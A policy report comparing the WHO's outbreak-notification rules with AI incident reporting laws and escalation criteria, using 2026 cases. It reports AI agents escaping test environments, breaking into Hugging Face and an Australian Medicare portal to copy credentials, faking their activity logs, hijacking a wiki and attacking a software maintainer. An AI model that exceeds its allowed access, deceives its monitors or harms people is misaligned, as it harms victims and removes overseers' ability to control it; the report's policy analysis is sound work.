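The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in its May 2021 review that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, so WHO could have declared one at least a week sooner. The panel described the Regulations as a conservative instrument that serves to "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", and argued that WHO should have told countries sooner to assume human-to-human spread as a precaution.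 Its harshest finding was that most governments did little after the declaration, and it called February 2020 a lost month.

| Outbreak | WHO learns of it | Emergency declared | Days between | Reported toll at declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | about 7,800 cases, 170 deaths |
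| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths |

The interval has shortened each time. Three cases are too few to prove that the system has improved, and Ebola was a known danger by 2026, unlike the new coronavirus in 2020.

### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

*The New IHR Amendments 2024* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) recounts how COVID-19 led governments to start two sets of negotiations at WHO, one to amend the Regulations and another to write a separate pandemic treaty. Governments adopted the amendments first, by consensus, on 1 June 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) set 19 September 2025 as the date they would bind most countries. States had ten months to opt out, and those that did nothing were taken to have accepted the amendments.

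The most visible change is a new level above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". It must be caused by a communicable disease that is doing, or is at high risk of doing, three things: spreading widely in several states, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies. The Ebola outbreak of 2026 did not qualify. The new level may help prompt action from governments that ignored the alarm of January 2020, but it does not make the first alarm earlier. Stocking's panel had wanted a lower level for that purpose. The United States proposed one in 2022, called an "intermediate public health alert", but negotiators dropped it.

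Smaller edits deal more directly with early warning. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended text with its changes marked. Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which describes the outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. A state with too little information to complete the test "should" keep WHO advised, where the old text had "may". If a government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states, though it must take the government's views into account. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf's panel had asked for more, including authority for WHO to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice, but the amendments grant neither power. The new committee that oversees implementation must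 work in a "non-punitive" manner, so a state that conceals an outbreak still faces no penalty under the treaty.

On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the United States rejected the amendments. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the terms were vague and threatened American sovereignty. The sovereignty objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. The United States then left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. A state can belong to the Regulations without belonging to WHO, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein do, so leaving WHO does not by itself settle whether the older rules still bind the United States. A notification system is much weaker without a country that has some of the best laboratories and outbreak intelligence.

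Governments adopted the separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but no state can ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would commit countries to quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in exchange for a share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want researchers to be able to use the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that nobody could then make anonymous users share the benefits. Talks in September 2026 ended without consensus, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). In November negotiators renewed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize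 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

The most useful thing to borrow from the Regulations is a short list of questions that an official can answer before knowing the cause. For example, Hugging Face could have called the July intrusion serious and unusual before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Gomez and colleagues have already borrowed the always-notify list for their AI criteria. The health record suggests that officials should accept many false alarms from such a test and rehearse it on invented cases to find out where they disagree.

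The right to act on unofficial reports may matter more for AI than for disease, since a victim, a security firm or a journalist will often notice an escaped agent before any government does. With it, an international body could have asked the US government about the intrusion as soon as Hugging Face published its disclosure. American officials would not have had the answer within 24 hours, but the request would have given them a reason to ask every large developer in the country to check its systems, four days before OpenAI found the stolen credentials.

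International reporting of AI incidents would also benefit from graded alerts, provided the scale starts low enough. Most AI incidents will fall far short of a global emergency, and a government that can only stay silent or raise the highest alarm will usually stay silent. Private consultation, modelled on article 8, would let it mention a worrying event without admitting fault.

Diagnosis is much harder to copy for AI emergencies. Laboratories in Kinshasa and Kampala, working on different patients, identified the same virus on the same day, and any competent laboratory could have checked their results. When tests in Ituri gave false negatives, a better test corrected the error. AI has no equivalent of a genetic sequence that a foreign government could use to identify what it is dealing with, and no machine can detect "loss of control" in a sample. Investigators of the July intrusion, for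 example, disagreed about the agents' goals.

Health officials also share an interest in stopping an outbreak, because no government owns the Ebola virus or gains an advantage from its spread. Tedros could thank Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" without embarrassing them. An AI model that escapes is a company's product and perhaps a national asset. COVID-19 showed that even in public health, cooperation can break down quickly once governments start to argue about who is to blame for an outbreak. With AI, that argument would start on the first day, because somebody built the system.

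## Which AI events should be reported and notified

Before a government can warn other states about an AI emergency, it has to learn of the event, usually from the company that built the system. The European Union, California, New York and China all require reports of at least some AI incidents. The Western rules mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt or something valuable has been destroyed, whereas Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations lets a health official act on an illness just because it is serious and unexplained. No law specifies which AI events a government should then report to other countries, though researchers have proposed tests.

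### What companies must tell their governments

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | Serious incidents | The AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
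| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| China's cyber-incident reporting measures | Network operators | Cyber incidents above a set grade | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Since 1 November 2025 |
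| China's National Emergency Response Plan | Government bodies | Emergencies, including AI security incidents | Higher levels of government | None specific to AI | Since February 2025 |

Article 55 covers models that can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers who sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists these as 2 to 15 days for the initial report, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

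Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidance on that article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly excludes general-purpose models. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours for a business that finds a serious incident in a system it uses, according to the law firm Freshfields. The EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

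Deadlines matter less than the definition of a serious incident. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the event must directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Two cases from 2026 show how much this leaves to the developer. OpenAI filed a report about the German programming wiki that its agents had taken over. The researchers who uncovered the episode counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), fewer than the 17,000 in Simon's account. A Commission spokesman confirmed the report in September but would not say when it was filed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has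 filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that whether OpenAI met its obligation depends on that date, since the law requires a report without undue delay.

In the other case, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office already knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Office can also compel companies to answer questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about the safety and security of advanced models. This power resembles the World Health Organization's right to ask a government to verify a rumour,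 except that the AI Office questions companies and can fine them for misleading answers.

California's law covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, and each counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

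SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in its whistleblower protections. There, according to the text on FindLaw, a theft of weights also counts if it leads to damage or loss of property. So if thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts and nobody was injured, the theft would count as a critical safety incident when an employee raised it, but the company would have to report it only if the losses exceeded a billion dollars.

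New York has copied California's definition. It has shortened the deadline to 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The final version of the RAISE Act, signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The report can be too brief to be of much use to another government. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

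China's cyber-incident measures require whoever runs the affected network to report the incident. The operator need not know whether AI was involved or who was behind the attack. This would have helped in July, because Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did.

None of these rules requires a government to warn a foreign state, though EU members receive some information from one another through the Commission. Arnold and Llerena note that article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they first conclude confidentiality agreements. California's statute, also on Counsel Stack, allows but does not require officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, and requires them to consider trade secrets and national security first. International warnings depend on those reports reaching the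 federal government, because it conducts foreign policy. A federal reporting law would remove the need for states to pass reports on, and both California's and New York's laws leave room for one. Davis Polk notes that New York's new oversight office may accept federal rules as an alternative to its own.

Reports would also be easier to combine if they used the same format. In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and the Commission aims to align its draft guidance with the OECD's work where possible. But the framework is for describing and comparing incidents, not for raising an alarm. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its entry on July's events, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), is dated 23 August. The entry merges incidents at OpenAI,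 Meta and Anthropic into one summary, which readers could take to mean that all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face. A program generated part of the text, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as its official view.

### Eight questions for an international response

The most detailed test for when to notify other countries is the set of eight criteria compared earlier with the nuclear treaty. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) chose these criteria from 27 candidates and arranged them in a flow chart with three outcomes. "Escalate" means that states should mobilise together. "Alert" means sending other states information, or help if they lack the capacity to respond. "Discard" means that the incident needs no international response, though the developer or its government may still need to act.

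1. *Was AI a causal factor?* Assessors record how confident they are. They drop the incident only if they are reasonably sure that AI played no part, and otherwise keep it open while they look for evidence.
2. *Is the system in scope?* The framework itself excludes no field of use, but some laws do. The AI Act, for example, exempts military systems.
3. *Does the incident call for immediate escalation?* It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer has no confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. Assessors don't wait for harm.
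4. *Is it part of a pattern?* Assessors look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar pattern of use and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If they find a match, they add up the harm and assess the cluster as one incident.
5. *How bad is the harm?* It must fall into one of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. Level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale means escalation.
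6. *Does containing it require other countries?* Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad or if the harm is irreversible. Otherwise a spreading incident leads to an alert.
7. *Does permanent damage in one country affect others?* If so, assessors escalate even though the incident is no longer spreading.
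8. *Was it a serious near miss?* The framework recommends an alert if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could occur at another developer or in another country. Otherwise assessors discard the incident.

To judge permanence, the framework uses a number D between 0 and 1, the share of the change from the pre-incident state that nobody can undo. Assessors estimate D separately for four things: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the effects on society. For example, a developer might stop a system from doing further harm (D near 0) but never regain control of it (D = 1). In that case, the framework also sets D to 1 for the technical and social damage. Nobody knows D in the first hours, so the decision is based on the highest value consistent with the first reports, which Gomez and colleagues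 call D_ceiling.

They also sketch a formula for the total damage, I = (C × N × D) + C_r. C is the cost per affected person or organisation, N is how many are affected, and C_r is the cost of reaching a new working state. The formula is meant as background for regulators, and assessors don't need it to decide whether to escalate.

Gomez and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their framework, because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours and states may need to cooperate whatever the cause. This suits a warning meant to limit spreading harm, but it is much less suitable for a message meant to prevent retaliation, because the other government most wants to know the intent. Suppose an agent from an American company briefly enters a foreign ministry's network and does no damage. If the company can stop it and no similar incidents turn up, the framework could well lead assessors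 to discard the case, even though the intrusion might start a dangerous confrontation.

### A test on ten incidents

The team applied the framework to ten incidents, all from before the July intrusion, and varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result changed.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
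| Users of xAI's Grok generate non-consensual sexualised images, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Researchers get into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and find 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| An agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert |
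| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly doesn't tell the authorities about violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-generated articles | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

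The fourth gate was useful for the Grok images because no single image was severe enough to escalate, but thousands with the same cause were. The ChatGPT case was harder because assessors could not tell, for any individual user, whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot. The team suggests comparing rates of harm with a baseline instead.

These results show how the framework works in practice but not how accurate it is, because the people who wrote the rules also chose the cases and applied the rules to them, with no independent answers to check against. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and call for exercises with a wider group. Haustein's study of the health rules was a stronger test because contact points around the world judged the same invented outbreaks. The framework's sample is also slightly smaller than it looks, since the two Russian cases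 share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

Some of the outcomes can be disputed under the framework's own rules. Under the first gate, an incident stays open if AI's role is unclear, as it may have been in the ricin plot. In the software maintainer's case, nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model, so no developer had confirmed that it could stop the agent. Under a literal reading of the third gate, that case should be escalated, but the team assigned it an alert.

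### How a threshold can miss a serious event

*Designing escalation criteria* also compares the framework with the EU and California rules and finds three features that make those rules miss serious events. The team's shorter paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth.

The most serious problem is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has copied its model's weights, but not what they do with them afterwards. If it has to report only once somebody is hurt, it may never learn that it has to report. Neither law requires a report of a near miss on its own, and under the EU Code the AI Office may learn of one only from a four-weekly update or final report on a different, serious incident.

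Most rules also apply to each event separately. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a way to combine small incidents with a common cause, whereas EU rules for banks already combine related computer failures over six months. Combining incidents across companies is difficult because each company sees only its own. Some patterns don't show up in any developer's data. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence services and journalists uncovered the state-run influence campaigns, which had produced no signal in developers' systems.

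Legal wording can also be hard to apply during an incident. An on-call engineer can tell whether a model has stopped responding to commands, but not whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The team proposes that regulators agree in advance on measurable signs to use in place of such phrases.

The fourth feature is the assumption that every incident has a beginning, but slow harms, such as distress among ChatGPT users, do not. A regulator could instead set a baseline for such harms and require a report when they rise sharply above it. But nobody has enough data to say what is normal, and the developers that hold most of the data would in effect set their own baselines.

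### Simpler definitions

Eight gates are a lot for two rival governments to agree on, and others have proposed single tests. Triolo's test, unauthorised access by an AI agent to computers in the other country, is easy to check and requires no proof of damage. But it would also cover trivial cases, and reports of criminals using agents to break into systems could overwhelm the channel. It would not cover a stolen model until someone used it.

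The threshold Chan expects, serious physical or economic harm, would produce few messages, and officials would take each one seriously. But as with the laws, the message would come only after the damage.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, defines an AI emergency as an event that needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Future Society, another policy organisation, grades events in a similar way. An "incident" is contained and recoverable, an "emergency" moves faster and needs immediate national or international intervention, and a "crisis" is already causing large-scale harm. These definitions can cover the theft of a model before anyone is hurt. But officials have to judge how large a response an event needs before they understand it, and two governments looking at the same facts may disagree.

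### The Hugging Face intrusion under each rule

The July intrusion shows how much these rules differ. Applying the tests meant for use between states requires supposing that Hugging Face had been in another country.

| Rule | Report or notification required? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably yes | Whether the breach was serious enough |
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials | No deaths or injuries; disagreement over deception |
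| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Same definition as SB 53 |
| China's cyber-incident measures | Possibly, from Hugging Face | How much damage the victim suffered |
| The eight criteria | Alert or escalate | How to read the third and fourth gates |
| Triolo's test | Yes | Agents broke in without permission |
| Chan's test | Probably no | Limited economic harm, no physical harm |
| IAPS's definition | Probably no | A few companies could handle it |

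Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the intrusion reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The intrusion fits the Code better than it fits the Act's list of harms. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Code's signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, once they see a "reasonable likelihood" that their model caused it. But the AI Office could not enforce any of this in July, because its powers to do so began on 2 August.

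California reached the opposite conclusion. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but had no evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought that a test of hacking ability was not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company, so the exemption for tests might not apply. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

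On 26 August, 16 days after Snow's answer, METR published its findings. According to Mission Local's account, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This greatly strengthens the case for deception, though it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. Snow may still be right about the law. But officials could not have applied the test properly on 10 August, because one of its conditions depended on facts that took investigators weeks to find. Arnold and Llerena object to the law for this reason, since a report is supposed to produce such facts. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, involved dangerous capabilities or exposed a failure of security, and would accept a simple notice at first if a full report would interfere with containment.

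California's emergency office defends the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern about volume is fair, but the state could exclude ordinary breaches and still require reports of escaped agents. OpenAI now wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

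Applying the eight criteria to the Hugging Face intrusion gives more than one answer. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, AI was clearly involved and the case was in scope. No known developer could confirm that it could shut the agents down, so the third gate, read literally, required escalation that day. However, the team's treatment of the unidentified agent that attacked a software maintainer suggests a milder response. After 20 July, OpenAI knew that the agents were its own and could stop them, although it did not find the last running version until 29 July.

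If assessors judged that OpenAI had control, the outcome would depend on the fourth gate. OpenAI's agents had stopped editing the German wiki on 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Both incidents involved agents using the internet in ways their developer had not intended, which is enough to link them within the 60-day window. If a hijacked wiki counts as harm, the combined incident would include harm in both Germany and the United States and would be escalated at the sixth gate. Without that link, the intrusion would probably reach the last gate, because the harm was real but below level 4 and was no longer spreading by 16 July. KQED cites more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, but that count would not raise the level because the scale measures damage. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, so the last gate would produce an alert if assessors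 believed that the agents could easily have done severe damage.

An alert on 16 July would have been most useful, but none of the laws would have produced one, because a developer cannot report an incident it doesn't know it has caused. OpenAI found the stolen credentials on 20 July. Counting from that date, the Code would have given it until 25 July to report, and California's law, had it applied, until 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either deadline.

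### False alarms and missed events

A low threshold produces more false alarms, and the number depends heavily on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose one AI incident in a hundred needed an international response, and a test for AI performed like Annex 2 in the study described earlier, which ruled out only 38% of the events that didn't matter. The test would almost always catch the real emergency, but it would also flag about 61 of the other 99 incidents. A ministry that received 62 warnings with only one real emergency among them would soon stop reading them closely.

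This is a strong argument against using the highest level of alarm for every flagged event, but a much weaker one against telling other governments at all. Sending a warning makes sense when p × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that the event is dangerous abroad, H is the harm the warning would prevent, and C is the burden of sending and handling it. If the burden of a short technical alert is a thousandth of the harm it might prevent, the alert is worth sending when the chance of danger is above one in a thousand. Waking a head of government needs better evidence because it takes far more attention and carries a much greater risk of a misjudged reaction.

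The threshold should therefore be lowest for a company's reports to its own government. These reports take little effort and can stay confidential, and officials can discard most of them. Alerts to other states could cover serious near misses and unauthorised access by agents whose developer is unknown. Immediate escalation should be limited to a short list of events similar to those covered by the framework's third gate. That gate does not cover accidents that another government could mistake for an attack, so two rival powers would have to add these to their own list, even when the damage is slight.

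## Why states and companies conceal or delay

Even a well-drafted threshold works only if someone chooses to report an event that meets it. Reporting can harm the sender more than silence does, at least at first. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl for nearly three days, and China took almost three months to report SARS. AI companies now face the same choice, and in 2026 several had to make it within a few months of one another.

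### The choice as an inequality

A state that considers only its own interests will notify others when

C < p × A + B

Here C is the harm to the state from disclosing the event, such as lost trade, and p is the chance that someone else exposes the event if the state keeps quiet. A is the added penalty for being found out, which includes the losses the state had hoped to avoid and anger at its silence. B is the value of the help that a warning brings. A company deciding whether to tell its government or a victim faces the same calculation.

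Take an invented example. A country discovers an outbreak and expects disclosure to cost it $100 million in trade. It puts the chance of exposure at 20%, the penalty at $300 million and the value of foreign help at $20 million. The right-hand side comes to $80 million, so the country keeps quiet. Any one of four changes would flip the decision (all figures are invented and in millions of dollars):

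| Change | C | p × A + B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | Keep quiet |
| Chance of exposure rises to 30% | 100 | 110 | Notify |
| Penalty for concealment rises to 450 | 100 | 110 | Notify |
| Help rises to 50 | 100 | 110 | Notify |
| Trading partners treat honest reporters more mildly, so C falls to 70 | 70 | 80 | Notify |

The expected penalty for concealment is the chance of exposure, p, multiplied by the penalty if exposed, A, so threats achieve little when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure were 2%, this country would disclose only if the penalty exceeded $4 billion.

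Officials seldom calculate like this, and the person who decides may not be the one who bears the consequences. Because a government can postpone a notification but cannot retract one, waiting another day looks sensible while the event might still resolve on its own. This helps explain why delay is so common even among governments that never intend to hide an event permanently.

### What honest reporting has cost

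Before 2007, the International Health Regulations required states to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, some countries did not report because they feared an overreaction, citing what had happened to countries that did. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, importers refused its food and tourists stayed away, and the loss is usually estimated at about $770 million. India's plague outbreak of 1994 led foreign governments to stop flights and block goods, and common estimates of the loss are around $1.7 billion. Both figures are rough, since nobody can observe what exports would have been without the disease. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note, lists these two outbreaks and the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire as the reasons governments began to revise the Regulations.

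The revision did not solve the problem. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

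Governments impose such barriers even when health officials advise against them. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, examined why 47 states did so during the 2009 flu pandemic and argues that leaders use barriers as political cover to avoid losing support at home. This makes C hard to reduce by agreement. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, explains that states have reason to hide outbreaks because other states cannot credibly promise to react with restraint.

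Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness to report, as well as weak surveillance, caused delays. The two causes are hard to separate because governments don't record their motives. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* counted 347 outbreaks with known start dates in the same years. More than half were in Africa, where a government may have few laboratories and also depend heavily on a few exports, which gives it a reason to delay. If reluctance accounts for even part of the delay, better laboratories alone will not remove it.

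### Exposure, penalties and help

SARS shows how weak the penalty for concealment can be. On 11 February 2003, China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to WHO. It later acknowledged that the outbreak dated from 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. The delay broke no treaty, because the rules at the time did not cover new diseases. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* puts the eventual toll at more than 8,000 infections in 29 countries and the cost to the world economy at $30 billion to $100 billion. China bore only part of that cost, so a government can judge that silence benefits it even when the total loss across all countries is heavy.

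Outsiders can raise the chance that concealment is exposed. The same study links wider internet access and a free press to shorter reporting delays, though countries that have both may differ in other ways too. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 matched reports from 2003 to mid-2009 and found that ProMED, the specialists' outbreak service, published about four days before WHO on average, and 54 days before it in one case. Part of the average gap probably reflects the time WHO spent checking reports, so it overstates how long governments held back.

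The best evidence on whether help encourages reporting comes from meningitis. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* tracked reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after a 1987 outbreak linked to the Hajj led to stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims. After a large epidemic in 1996, an international scheme began supplying vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and more of the previously silent countries began to report. Both changes were in the direction the inequality predicts, though the study cannot rule out other causes.

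### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States).

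The agent ran commands on the server, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent read anyone's medical records.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began reviewing old test runs, and on 11 August it discovered the breach. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention it. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator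 did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September.

About 93 days passed between the break-in and the news reaching the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for 30 days before telling Australia, and the Australian government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

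OpenAI said it was silent for a month because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. His explanation is plausible, and nothing made public so far suggests that OpenAI decided to hide the breach permanently.

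But OpenAI's message was inaccurate even after the extra month. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its statement later that month listed credentials among the data the model had retrieved. Kwon concluded at the hearing that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. When another agent got into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new monitoring that raises an alarm during tests.

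Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the email. If so, p was close to zero, Australia had little help to offer, and the inequality predicts that OpenAI would have stayed silent, but it didn't. Perhaps staff thought the victim had a right to know. The calculation may also have changed after the Hugging Face incident, because the review that led OpenAI to contact more than 100 organisations involved too many people for anyone to rely on its results staying secret.

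### Not knowing and not telling

Other developers found similar breaches in their own tests, and their delays in disclosing them had different causes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most complete timeline. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started searching its records two days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. It found three incidents the next day and contacted the affected organisations three days after that. A wider search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

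| Breach | Happened | Developer found it | Victim told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of them | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September | September |
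| Google, three companies | May | Date not reported | Date not reported | 18 September |

Mynavi News also reports that Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse Spark 1.1 model during an evaluation, but gives no dates from which to calculate a delay. Google's four months may not be comparable with Anthropic's six days, because Google's figure runs from the breach and Anthropic's runs from discovery to publication. Measured from the breach, Anthropic's earliest case would come to more than six months.

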